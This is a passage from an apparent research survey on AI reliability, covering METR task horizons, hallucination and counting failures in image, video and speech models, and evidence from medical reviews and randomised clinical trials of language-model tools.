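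The choice of tasks matters too. METR's main suite consists of well-specified tasks that a computer can mark, and *How to game the METR plot* objects that AI companies train their models to do these kinds of work. In November 2026, METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities are still improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

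The evidence therefore suggests that reliability is improving about as fast as ability on well-specified tasks. Progress is probably slower where success depends on judgement, but the evidence for this comes from only a few tasks.

Even where the two horizons grow at the same pace, users may not notice fewer failures. An agent's success rate rises on the tasks it already has, but a manager who assigns tasks twice as long each time the horizons double will see the same share fail as before.

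## Do image, video and speech models fail in the same ways?

Most of the evidence so far concerns models that write text or act as agents. Images have come up mainly as a source of errors, as in Humanity's First Exam, where visual errors made up 73% of the wrong answers. Researchers use different tests for models that read images, generate images, produce video or transcribe speech, and some of the failures have no counterpart in text.

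These models are most reliable at producing output that looks or sounds good. Yang and colleagues credit image generators with photorealistic pictures and video generators with fine detail and scenes that stay coherent over time. *Exploring generative artificial intelligence* (Shoitan, Moussa and colleagues, 2026) describes the artificial voices of WaveNet, a 2016 DeepMind model, as often indistinguishable from real ones. In *Qwen-Image-Bench* (2026), professional annotators gave OpenAI's GPT Image 2 an average of 9.48 out of 10 for picture quality, compared with 5.20 for GPT Image 1, from 2025. A good-looking picture can still fail to match the request, for example by showing four cats when the user asked for five.

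### Models that read images

Object hallucination means that a model mentions something that isn't in the picture. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, introduced a simple measure called CHAIR, which compares a model's description with a list of the objects that people have marked in the image:

CHAIR = objects mentioned that are not in the image / all objects mentioned

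If a description names ten objects and one of them is absent, it scores 10%. The measure favours short descriptions, because a model that names only the most obvious object will rarely be wrong.

Li, Du and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* by using yes-or-no questions, such as "Is there a chair in the image?" Half the questions in their test, POPE, are about objects that are present and half are about objects that are absent. The researchers chose the absent objects at random, from the most common objects in the collection, or from those that usually appear alongside something in the picture. Questions about this last group are the hardest. Given a picture of a dining table without a chair, a model may answer that there is one because most pictures of dining tables include chairs.

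POPE scores can also be misleading. A model that answers "yes" to every question gets 50% of them right, but its F1 score is 67%, because half of its "yes" answers are correct and it misses no object present. Researchers therefore also need to report how often a model answers "yes".

Neither test shows whether a model can count objects or tell where they are. Some of the best recent evidence comes from using image-reading models to grade generated pictures and comparing the grades with human answers. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) did this with Gemini 2.5 Flash on 117 difficult questions. A typical one is whether the dice in a picture add up to 131. Asked directly, the model agreed with the human majority on 68.4% of the questions. Agreement rose to 91.5% when the model first marked the relevant objects with boxes or lines and an ordinary program then did the counting and geometry.

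*Can Text-to-Image Models Draw from the Right Frame of Reference?* (2026) has a similar result for spatial relations. An image-reading model was 65.0% accurate by itself, while a system that added separate tools for finding objects and estimating depth reached 87.1%. Both results suggest that a model can often recognise individual objects but loses accuracy when it has to combine them into a count or a spatial relation in one step. They don't give a general error rate, because Gemini 2.5 Flash is a cheap model from 2025 and both sets of questions concern generated pictures, which may differ from photographs.

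### How GenEval checks a generated picture

Image generators have the same trouble with counting and spatial relations. They also have trouble with attribute binding, which means giving each property to the right object. For example, a request for a brown dog and a black cat may produce a black dog and a brown cat.

GenEval (2023) uses 553 short prompts to test counts, colours and positions. An object detector first draws a box around each object it recognises. To check a count, GenEval counts the boxes. To check a colour, it removes the background and uses a second model, CLIP, to pick the colour that fits best. To check a position, it compares the coordinates of two boxes. The position check can reject a correct picture of a suitcase under a table because the two boxes overlap too much.

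The program agreed with human judges on 83% of images when GenEval was new. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with eight generators and more than 23,000 human judgements. The table shows four of the generators.

| Generator | GenEval's automatic score | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8% | 42.5% |
| Bagel | 78.8% | 87.7% |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4% | 92.4% |
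| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4% | 93.1% |

From the oldest generator to Gemini, the human score rises by about 51 points but the automatic score by only 31. GenEval ranks Gemini third of these four, whereas people rank it first. Kamath and colleagues call this divergence "benchmark drift". The detector was trained on an older collection of photographs, in which, for example, people or chairs usually surround a dining table, so it can miss a correctly drawn table in a newer generator's style. With more detailed versions of the prompts, Gemini's human score was 96.7%, which leaves GenEval little room to measure further improvement.

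Developers still publish GenEval scores. *UniSpark* (2026), a new image model, scores 0.99 for single objects, 0.73 for attribute binding, 0.68 for counting and 0.67 for position. This order of difficulty is believable because human judges found much the same, but some of the apparent failures may be correct pictures that GenEval's detector misread.

### Why longer requests fail

GenEval 2 has 800 prompts that each combine three to ten "atoms", meaning objects, properties, numbers or relations. "Four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows" has seven atoms. When people judged the results, the best generator, Qwen-Image with rewritten prompts, got 85.3% of the atoms right but only 35.8% of the complete prompts.

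Much of this difference comes from multiplying probabilities. If a generator gets each atom right 85.3% of the time, independently of the others, its chance of satisfying a prompt with n atoms is 0.853ⁿ. That is 62% for three atoms and 20% for ten, and the average over all eight lengths is 38%, close to the measured 35.8%. A generator can therefore fail most complicated scenes even if its accuracy on each atom is no lower than in simple ones.

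Kamath and colleagues found that the leading image generators were good at objects and fairly good at properties, but much weaker at counts, spatial relations and actions such as one animal chasing another. Qwen-Image drew the right objects 99% of the time but placed them correctly relative to each other 60% of the time. Many property errors occurred when a prompt gave different properties to different objects.

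Later studies use GenEval 2's automatic score instead of human judges. An image-reading model answers one question per atom, and the score for a prompt with n atoms is the geometric mean of the probabilities it assigns to the right answers:

score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

This method can give a high score to a picture that a person would mark wrong. If nine atoms have a probability of 0.99 and the tenth has 0.1, for example, the picture scores 79%. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image scored 44.6% by this method and 31.0% with human judges. The automatic scores below are therefore useful for comparing systems, but they don't measure the share of pictures that are fully correct.

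| System | GenEval 2 automatic score |
|---|---|
| Qwen-Image | 33.8% |
| Qwen-Image with its standard prompt rewriting | 52.8% |
| Qwen-Image retrained on ordinary descriptions | 56.2% |
| Qwen-Image retrained on structured descriptions | 72.5% |
| FLUX.2 Klein 9B | 34.2% |
| FLUX.2 Klein 9B with checking and repair | 71.5% |

The Qwen-Image results come from Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation*, a ByteDance study. In their system, a language model turns the user's request into a form that lists every object with its properties, position and relations to the others. They trained one version of the generator on these forms and another on ordinary prose, with the same images and the same amount of training. The prose version scored 16 points lower. This is good evidence that the generator can often draw scenes that it gets wrong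 from an ordinary prompt. It gets them wrong partly because prose describes the layout loosely or not at all.

*EPIC* (2026) keeps the same generator and adds a system to check its pictures. The system lists the prompt's requirements, tests each one with detectors and other tools, and then edits the picture or draws a new one. It needed an average of 13.6 generator or editor runs per prompt. Drawing 32 pictures and choosing the best with a ranking model reached only 41.6%, so the gain came mostly from identifying what was wrong.

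The improvement may not extend much beyond this kind of prompt. In a blind comparison on a different set of 200 prompts, people showed no statistically significant preference for EPIC's images over those from a single attempt, either for quality or for matching the prompt.

### The hardest requests

The newest image generators do much better on the older tests, so Hu and colleagues wrote 801 prompts meant to be very difficult. One is for 23 dice that add up to 131, and another is for a compass on a boat with its needle pointing towards the setting sun. The strict score below is the percentage of prompts for which a picture meets every difficult requirement. "Hidden calculation" covers prompts like the dice one, where the system has to work something out before drawing.

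| System | All prompts | Quantity and precision | Space and 3D | Hidden calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro (Google) | 23.9% | 17.1% | 11.2% | 38.1% |
| GPT-Image-2.5 (OpenAI) | 14.9% | 13.2% | 18.4% | 6.5% |
| GPT-Image-2.5, prompts rewritten by GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.0% | 24.3% | 12.5% | 55.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra, drawing with code | 40.5% | 40.8% | 26.7% | 58.4% |

GPT-Image-2.5's score on hidden calculation rose from 6.5% to 55.8% when a language model rewrote the prompt. The language model can work out which number each die should show, so the generator only has to draw it. But the score on space and 3D fell from 18.4% to 12.5% with the same rewriting. Most of the dice failures therefore seem to come from missing reasoning, while the spatial failures seem to have another cause.

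GPT-6 Astra, a language model, did best by writing a program that draws the picture. A program can repeat a shape exactly 35 times, but its pictures were less attractive than those of the best image generators.

These percentages are a poor guide to performance on ordinary requests, because the prompts were designed to be hard. The comparison between strong and weak generators is also inexact, because the researchers left out any picture in which the grading system couldn't locate the relevant objects, and this happened much more often with weaker generators. If many of those pictures were failures, the weaker generators' scores are too high.

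The meaning of a spatial request also depends on the point of view. "To the left of the chair" can mean left as the viewer sees it or left from the direction the chair faces. In *Can Text-to-Image Models Draw from the Right Frame of Reference?*, GPT-Image-2 was 68.2% accurate when the prompt used the camera's viewpoint but 38.2% accurate when it used the viewpoint of an object in the scene. When the prompt uses the chair's viewpoint, a generator has to draw the chair facing the correct way and put the other object on the correct side.

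### Testing the physics of generated video

A video generator can also produce a convincing scene in which the wrong thing happens. Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* by filming real experiments. Their benchmark, Physics-IQ, has 66 scenarios covering mechanics, optics, magnetism, fluids and heat. In one, a row of dominoes falls with a rubber duck standing in the middle. The researchers filmed two takes of each scenario from three angles, producing 396 eight-second videos.

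A model sees either the first three seconds or only the last frame of those three seconds, usually with a written description, and has to generate the next five. A program then compares the result with the real recording. One of its four measures is

spatial overlap = area with motion in both videos / area with motion in either video

If the motion covers equal areas in the two videos and half of each area overlaps, the score is one-third. Two other measures account for when the motion happens and how much there is, and the last compares the frames pixel by pixel. Two real takes of an experiment never match exactly, so the researchers set 100% at the level of agreement between them.

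The tested models included Sora and Runway Gen 3, and the best scored 29.5%. How realistic a model's videos looked was unrelated to how well they followed physics. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the result is more useful as evidence that videos can look realistic without following physics than as a current score.

A later audit, *Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026), found problems with the benchmark itself. It judged 69 of the 198 test prompts unclear, including some that described the experiment incorrectly. In 59 of the videos, the program also measured motion unrelated to the physics, such as that of the apparatus. The original formula also gave some experiments more weight than others. After fixing these problems, the researchers ranked six newer models, including Sora 2 and Grok Imagine Video, under the old and new versions. The two rankings had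 a Kendall's tau of 0.46, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. About a quarter of all pairs of models changed places, so small differences in the original scores mean little.

*VideoPhy-2*, by Bansal, Peng and colleagues (2025), uses human raters instead of a recording to judge videos. The prompts describe about 200 actions, many involving sport or objects. Raters give each video one score from 1 to 5 for how well it matches the prompt and another for how well it follows everyday physics. A video passes if both scores are at least 4. The best model passed on only 22% of the hardest prompts, and violations of conservation of mass and momentum were common.

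A rater can accept any plausible outcome but may miss a subtle error. Physics-IQ compares each video with an exact target, so it penalises a believable video if, for example, a ball rolls slightly further left than it did in the laboratory.

### Do video models represent the physical world?

Researchers disagree about what such failures mean, and Motamed and colleagues set out both positions. On one view, a model can't predict the next frame well unless it has learned how objects move and fall, just as language models gained wide abilities from predicting the next token. On the other, a model that only observes can't intervene to separate cause from coincidence, and it can make a video look real by repeating common patterns from its training data.

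In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained video generators on simulated shapes that moved at constant speed, collided or followed the curve of a thrown ball, so they knew the exact laws behind the motion. The models were nearly perfect when the test speeds and sizes were within the range of the training data. They got better at new combinations of familiar elements as the training data became more varied. But they failed when speeds or sizes fell outside the training range, and more data and larger models didn't solve the problem.

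The mistakes suggest why. The models seemed to imitate the most similar training example, and they gave most weight to colour, followed by size, speed and shape. For example, models trained on red balls and blue squares tended to turn a blue ball into a blue square, a change that a learned law of motion would not explain.

Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025), from Google DeepMind, reach a much more favourable conclusion in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*. Three of them had also worked on Physics-IQ. They gave Veo 3, Google's video generator, a starting image and a written instruction, and examined more than 18,000 of the resulting videos. The model could outline objects, edit pictures, complete symmetrical patterns and move a marker through a maze, though Google had not trained it specifically for these tasks. It solved 78% of small mazes within ten tries, compared with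 14% for Veo 2.

The maze result measures capability, not reliability. If all the mazes were equally hard, a model that succeeded on one try in seven would solve about 78% of them within ten tries. The public version of Veo 3 also includes a language model that rewrites prompts, so the video generator may not have produced the results on its own. To check this, the researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro several of the tasks, including the mazes, and it couldn't reliably solve them from the image alone.

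Kang and colleagues controlled all of their models' training data, so they could tell new cases from familiar ones. They showed that predicting frames does not by itself guarantee that a model learns a general law. But their models were small and trained on only a few moving shapes, so the results are weak evidence about a generator trained on a vast collection of real video. Wiedemer and colleagues tested such a generator and showed that it can do useful things nobody specifically trained it to do. They couldn't show that those things were new to it, because the training data may well include videos of people solving mazes.

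Both findings could therefore be true. A model that imitates similar examples will succeed more often as its training data covers more of the world, and this can look like knowledge of physical laws. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to test a large model on physical situations that they know are missing from its training data. The domino row with a rubber duck is an attempt at this, but nobody outside the developers can check what the training data contained.

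### Invented text in transcripts

Speech recognition has a failure that the standard measure nearly hides. That measure is the word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words actually spoken

If a system adds an invented ten-word sentence to the transcript of a 5,000-word meeting, the error rate rises by only 0.2 percentage points, about the same as for ten misspelled names. But the invented sentence may lead readers to believe wrongly that somebody agreed to something.

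*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) examined how OpenAI's Whisper transcribed recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often causes long pauses. In 2023, about 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. The researchers judged 38% of these inventions harmful, for example because they added violence or a false claim about a person. Inventions were more common for speakers with aphasia and in recordings with more silence.

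The researchers looked for invented text by transcribing the recordings twice and comparing the two transcripts. This works because invented text often changes between runs, but it misses invented text that is the same in both, so the true rate could have been higher. The rate also covers only Whisper as it was in 2023, and later versions may do better or worse.

The link with silence makes sense because Whisper writes text token by token, like a language model, using both the audio and the words it has already written. When there is no speech, the audio gives it little guidance, but it can still produce a plausible sentence. Older systems that match each stretch of sound to letters are less able to do this.

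Newer studies test the link directly by giving Whisper recordings without speech, for which the correct transcript is empty. Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, found that Whisper repeatedly produced a small set of phrases. A program can therefore search for these phrases and delete them, although it will sometimes delete one that a person really said.

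In *Calm-Whisper*, Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues (2025) looked inside the network for the cause of Whisper's invented text. They switched off the 20 attention heads in the decoder of a large version of Whisper, one at a time (a head is one of the parallel units that decide which earlier information to use). Three heads accounted for more than 75% of the inventions on a collection of city sounds. Retraining only those three on recordings without speech cut inventions on such recordings by more than 80% and raised the word error rate on ordinary speech by less than 0.1 percentage points. This is stronger evidence about cause than most studies of hallucination offer, because the researchers changed a specific part and the failure largely went away. The finding covers noise without speech and may not apply to pauses in a conversation.

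### Shared and separate failures

The clearest failure these models share is filling a gap with something typical. An image-reading model can report a chair that isn't there when it is shown a table, Whisper can transcribe silence as a familiar phrase, and a video model can turn a blue ball into a blue square like those in its training data. Language models do something similar when they invent a plausible refund policy.

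Image generators fit this pattern less well. In GenOlympiad, Nano Banana Pro scored 27.8% on prompts that contradict common sense, slightly above its 23.9% overall, and GPT-Image-2.5 scored 23.0% on them against 14.9% overall. If the models mainly fell back on typical scenes, these prompts should be among the hardest. The categories may differ in difficulty for other reasons, so the scores don't rule out that explanation, but exact numbers and spatial relations seem to be the bigger problem.

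Models that read images and models that draw them both have difficulty with counting and spatial relationships, a problem with no real equivalent in transcription. The accumulation of small errors is more widespread. One mistake makes the whole result wrong in a picture with ten requirements, as it does in a long Tower of Hanoi solution, but one wrong word in a transcript usually leaves the rest usable.

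Other failures occur only or mainly in one kind of model. Only video models can violate conservation of momentum from one frame to the next. Swapped colours are mainly a problem for image generators, which have to turn a sentence into a layout. The ByteDance results suggest that a more explicit description prevents many of these swaps.

The remedies differ as well. A model that reads an image or transcribes a recording has a source, so a person or a program can check its output against it, and the model can leave a passage blank when it is unsure. An image or video generator has only the request and can't leave uncertain parts of a scene blank, so users' practical options are to describe the scene more exactly beforehand or to check the result and try again.

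## Do good test results carry over to medicine?

Almost all the tests described so far left out the people who would use the results. Medicine offers evidence on what happens when those people are included, as researchers have published dozens of systematic reviews and have begun to run randomised trials in hospitals and clinics. The reviews conflict, with language models matching medical students in some and falling well short of specialists in others.

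### Four reviews with different verdicts

*Performance of large language models in medical licensing examinations* (Nouri, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2025) combines studies in which models answered questions from the exams doctors must pass to practise. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic performance comparison* (Takita, Kabata and colleagues, 2025) combines studies of diagnosis and compares the models with physicians. Two later reviews look beyond accuracy. *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Matsuoka, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) sorts studies by what they measured, using principles from the Japanese government's AI guidelines for business. *Concerns of Using Large Language Models in Health Care Research and Practice* (Yarar, Addis and colleagues, 2026) gathers the worries of clinicians and researchers from 42 reviews.

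| Review | Question | Literature up to | Models | Main number | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nouri and colleagues | How well do models answer exam questions? | February 2025 | Mostly GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 | 72% correct | Useful in teaching, but not as a replacement for other methods |
| Takita and colleagues | How often is the diagnosis right? | June 2024 | Mostly GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 | 52.1% correct | Promising, but below expert level |
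| Matsuoka and colleagues | Which aspects of safety do studies measure? | January 2025 | Any language model | Accuracy in 143 of 247 studies, privacy in 2, security in none | Too little evidence for high-stakes use |
| Yarar and colleagues | What are people worried about? | February 2026 | ChatGPT, other language models and AI in general | 40 of 42 reviews of "critically low" quality | Shared concerns, but poor evidence |

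The difference in tasks probably explains much of the 20-point gap between the two accuracy figures. All the exam studies used multiple-choice questions, so a model that guesses among five options still gets a fifth of the questions right on average. In 73 of the 83 diagnosis studies, the model had to write its answer in free text. The choice of models is a less likely cause, since GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 dominate both reviews.

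Both averages also mix stronger and weaker models. Nouri and colleagues pooled 63 results from five model families, though they describe these as 63 language models. GPT-4 supplied 30 of the results and averaged 81%, while GPT-3.5 supplied 23 and averaged 60%. Weighting each family's accuracy by its number of results gives 72%, the same as the pooled figure. If all 53 GPT results had come from GPT-4, the same calculation would give 80%. The pooled accuracy therefore depends heavily on how often researchers tested the older GPT-3.5. I², the share of the variation between results that chance can't explain, was 99%.

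The evidence comparing models with physicians is also limited. Takita and colleagues found no significant difference between the models and non-expert physicians, who were 0.6 percentage points more accurate. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 14.5 points in the models' favour to 15.7 points in the physicians' favour, so either group could be much more accurate. Expert physicians were 15.8 points more accurate than the models, with an interval from 4.4 to 27.1. Only 17 of the 83 studies included physicians, and a few of the 83 tested a model on just six or seven cases.

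Reviewers also judge the quality of the research differently. Takita and colleagues rated 76% of the studies they reviewed at high risk of bias, mainly because test sets were small and outsiders don't know what was in the models' training data. Nouri and colleagues rated most of the studies they reviewed at low risk, although exam questions can also leak into training data. They found 71% accuracy on internal exams and 73% on public question banks, which suggests that any effect of leaks was small. In *A systematic review of the limitations of large language models*, Khosravi, Zamaninasab and colleagues (2026) gave 81 studies an average score of 10 out of 12. Their checklist covers things like the source's authority and date, so a study with a tiny test set can still score well.

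### Accuracy and safety

The average accuracy in the safety review was 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1, almost the same as the exam result. Matsuoka and colleagues got this figure by averaging all the models within each study, and it rose to 0.78 when they took only the best model from each. They reach a much less favourable conclusion because they also asked what researchers had checked besides accuracy.

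Some of Matsuoka and colleagues' categories are broader than their names suggest. "Fairness and inclusiveness" had the lowest average score, 0.58, which they interpret as a sign that models struggle to produce equitable answers. But the category includes ratings of whether an answer is concise or comprehensive, so a low score may mean that the answers were too long. A language model sorted the measures into categories, and no independent human coding was available to check its work. The near-absence of privacy and security measures is harder to explain by sorting errors. Matsuoka and colleagues point out that it shows researchers rarely tested these things, not that the models did badly.

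Yarar and colleagues searched most recently, but 36 of their 42 reviews are from 2023 or 2024, and none is newer than 2025. They rated the reviews with AMSTAR-2, a standard checklist for systematic reviews, and none scored higher than "low". Only six had a protocol, for example. Many didn't list their studies clearly, so nobody can tell how often the same experiment was counted twice.

The umbrella review counts how many reviews raised each concern, not how often the models failed. Summed across professions, its figures show legal, ethical and safety concerns in 41 reviews, data quality and reliability concerns in 39, and cost concerns in seven. Yet the same reviews broadly agreed that the models performed as well as people or better. A reader could therefore draw a hopeful or a worrying message from much the same literature, depending on whether they looked at scores or concerns.

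### Has the use of real patient data increased?

An exam question gives the model the facts it needs, while a patient's record may be incomplete or contradictory. Bedi and colleagues examined 519 studies in a review of research up to early 2024. Only 5% used real patient data, according to Knott, Krebs and Kerscher (2026) in *Large language models in healthcare quality management*. Of the studies, 95.4% measured accuracy, 15.8% fairness and 1.2% calibration.

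The share of studies using real data has probably risen, though the exact size of the increase is uncertain because the reviews may define real data differently. *Accountability for large language models in health care* cites a later review of 4,609 clinical studies published between January 2022 and September 2025, of which 1,048, or about 23%, used real patient data. The share was similar in two reviews of single specialties, at 24.1% of 187 studies in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Ophthalmology* and 32% of 31 studies in *Large Language Models in Infectious Diseases*. In the ophthalmology review, another quarter of the studies didn't explain their data well enough for the reviewers to tell whether it was real.

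Even studies that use real patient data often run the model on old records, where its answers can't affect anyone's care. Only 19 of the 1,048 studies were prospective randomised trials, which randomly assign people to use a model or not and then follow what happens.

There is some direct evidence that the source of the cases matters. Triantafyllidis, Segkouli and colleagues (2025) report in *Large Language Models for Cardiovascular Disease, Cancer, and Mental Disorders* that agreement between models and tumour boards, the panels of specialists who plan cancer treatment, reached 70% with real patients and 95% with fictional ones. These are the highest figures from only three studies, so they are a rough guide at best. Gong, Bang and colleagues (2025), who reviewed 39 medical benchmarks, call the general problem a "knowledge-practice performance gap".

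### How people grade medical answers

Many medical questions have no single right answer, so researchers ask people to grade the models' responses. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026) reviewed 71 studies that did this, published up to July 2025. All but one tested ChatGPT. Panels generally had five graders or fewer, most often clinicians from a single specialty. The graders commonly used five-point scales and scoring guides that the researchers had written themselves.

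Yang, Ko and Woo grouped the criteria under six headings: accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity, safety and consistency. The same word could mean different things in different studies. For example, one study's definition of accuracy covered both agreement with medical guidelines and whether the information was up to date. Studies of clinical work focused more on guidelines and logic, while studies of public health information more often assessed whether a patient could understand the answer or be harmed by it. These differences are sensible, but they mean that a score of four out of five in one study isn't comparable with the same score in another.

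A rating of four out of five also isn't the same as being right 80% of the time. In the safety review, the median accuracy was 0.85 in studies that used rating scales and 0.72 in those that reported percentages. The tasks differed too, so this doesn't prove that graders are generous. But graders may have had reason to expect good answers, because in 24 of the 31 infectious-disease studies the researchers didn't hide which answers came from a model.

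Most of the infectious-disease studies asked the model each question only once, so they could not show whether it would answer the same way again. Khosravi and colleagues list 47 studies that mention gaps in accuracy and 11 that mention inconsistent answers. The second number may be low partly because few researchers checked for inconsistency.

### Few trials, and mostly of old models

*The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research 2023 to 2026* (2026), by Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, covers 11,628 records from PubMed, the main catalogue of medical research, dated January 2023 to June 2026. Only 84 (0.7%) were randomised trials. With other clinical trials and observational studies, the total is 296 (2.5%). Medical agents, which leave the most to the model, have some of the weakest evidence from practice. Research on them grew fastest of all the areas covered, but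 only seven of its 678 records were trials or observational studies.

As in other fields, the models tested in medical studies are increasingly old by the time the results are published. On average, studies in early 2023 were published about four months after the release of the newest model they named. By mid-2026, that gap had grown to 18 months. It would have reached almost 33 months if researchers had kept to the 2023 mix of models instead of moving to newer ones.

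Randomised trials provide the strongest evidence, but they tested some of the oldest models. The median trial tested a model released 21 months earlier, compared with three months for the median preprint. Of the 58 trials that named a model in the title or abstract, 36 (62%) tested a family that its developer had stopped updating. Only half of the 58 gave enough detail to identify the version, so the age of some models is uncertain. The map also treats "ChatGPT" and GPT-3.5 as one family, so a newer model would look older than it was if the abstract called it only "ChatGPT".

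Bin Tareaf and colleagues argue that trials lag because their designers choose old models, not because trials take a long time. They point out that the 22 trials of model families still in development used models about as recent as those in other studies. This doesn't separate the two causes, since a trial that started with GPT-3.5 in early 2023 and took two years would be grouped with the discontinued model families because it was slow. Their advice to design trials so that researchers can switch to a newer model partway through is still reasonable.

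### When people use the models

Exam scores leave out an important step, in which a person without medical training has to get useful advice out of the model. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested this step in a randomised study of 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom. (Bean also led the review of benchmarks described earlier.)

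Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions and revised them until they all agreed on what the patient should do, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms in each scenario. Each participant then worked through up to two scenarios as though they were at home with the symptoms described. They had to choose a course of action and name the conditions behind their choice.

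The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or no model. People without a model could use whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each group produced 600 answers between August and October 2024. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
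|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one in the final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chooses the right course of action | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% |

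The people without a model did better at naming relevant conditions. Their odds of naming one were 1.76 times those of the people with a model, enough to raise a success rate of 33% to about 46%. The groups didn't differ significantly on the course of action.

Information got lost in both directions between participants and models. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out details the model needed. Seven of those participants added more symptoms later. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of these were correct. Participants' final lists were hardly better, at 38.7%, so participants weren't good at picking out the right suggestions.

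The models also made mistakes. Two participants sent very similar descriptions of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. One was told to lie down in a dark room, and the other to seek emergency care.

Tests without human participants would not have predicted these results. Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 questions on the same conditions as the scenarios, taken from MedQA, a benchmark based on licensing exams. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20% on the matching scenario. The researchers also replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than people did, and their scores were unrelated to how hard people found each scenario.

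The contrast between 95% and 34.5% probably exaggerates the loss somewhat. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, which favours long answers, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. Llama 3 working alone was also not significantly better than its users at choosing a course of action. And the participants weren't ill, so they may have tried less hard than a worried patient would. But the comparison between randomly assigned groups doesn't depend on how the models did alone, and is good evidence that these three models didn't help. All three date from 2024 or earlier. A newer model might ask better questions, but only another study with real users could show whether that is enough to help them.

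### Trials in clinics

Two trials published in 2026 tested models in ordinary care and had more favourable results. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 9,691 patients enrolled in 2025 at 16 private clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree, provide the care there. The researchers randomly assigned 103 of them to work with or without a tool built on GPT-4o. The tool read the officers' notes as they wrote, suggested diagnoses and treatments, and showed a green, yellow or red signal to indicate how serious any problem was.

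The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, such as a return visit with unresolved symptoms or a missed diagnosis. It occurred in 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. They estimated that the tool might prevent up to 13 failures per 1,000 patients or cause one more. They had designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, so it could not establish whether the tool had a smaller benefit.

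Reviewers assessed 2,000 of the visits. With the tool, the odds that the notes contained an appropriate diagnosis were 74% higher, and the odds that they contained an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher. However, officers could copy the tool's suggestions into their notes, so some of this improvement may reflect changes in the notes more than changes in the care they gave.

An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts and judged the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. The officers followed the advice fully in only 195 cases and not at all in 232, and the panel considered their decisions justified in only 284. Good advice often did not change what people did, as in the British study, even though these users had medical training. The panel linked none of the six deaths or 27 hospital admissions to the tool,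 but Agweyu and colleagues note that the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, report a clearer benefit from a trial with 2,069 participants at two hospitals in western China. Before seeing a specialist, some patients talked to a chatbot that asked about their symptoms and medical history and wrote a report for the doctor. Their consultations were 28.7% shorter than those of patients who didn't use it, averaging 3.14 minutes instead of 4.41. They also rated ease of communication with the doctor higher, at 3.99 out of 5 compared with 3.44. The results were about the same whether or not staff helped patients use the chatbot.

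Doctors spent about 15 seconds reading each chatbot report and 4 seconds reading each ordinary one. Including this time reduces the saving in doctors' time slightly, to about 24%. Patients' total time went up because they first spent three and a half minutes with the chatbot. Doctors rated the chatbot's reports far more useful than the ordinary ones, but the ordinary ones contained only the patient's age and sex. The trial's main outcomes were time and ratings, so it doesn't show whether patients' health improved.

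The chatbot's design may explain why it worked better than the models in the British study. Participants in that study had to decide what to tell the model and which of its suggestions to believe, and they did both badly. The Chinese chatbot asked the questions itself, over about nine turns, and a specialist judged what it produced. Tao and colleagues also looked for signs that doctors were simply adopting its conclusions, and found no systematic difference between doctors' notes for patients who had used it and those for patients who had not.

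## Do good test results carry over to software and office work?

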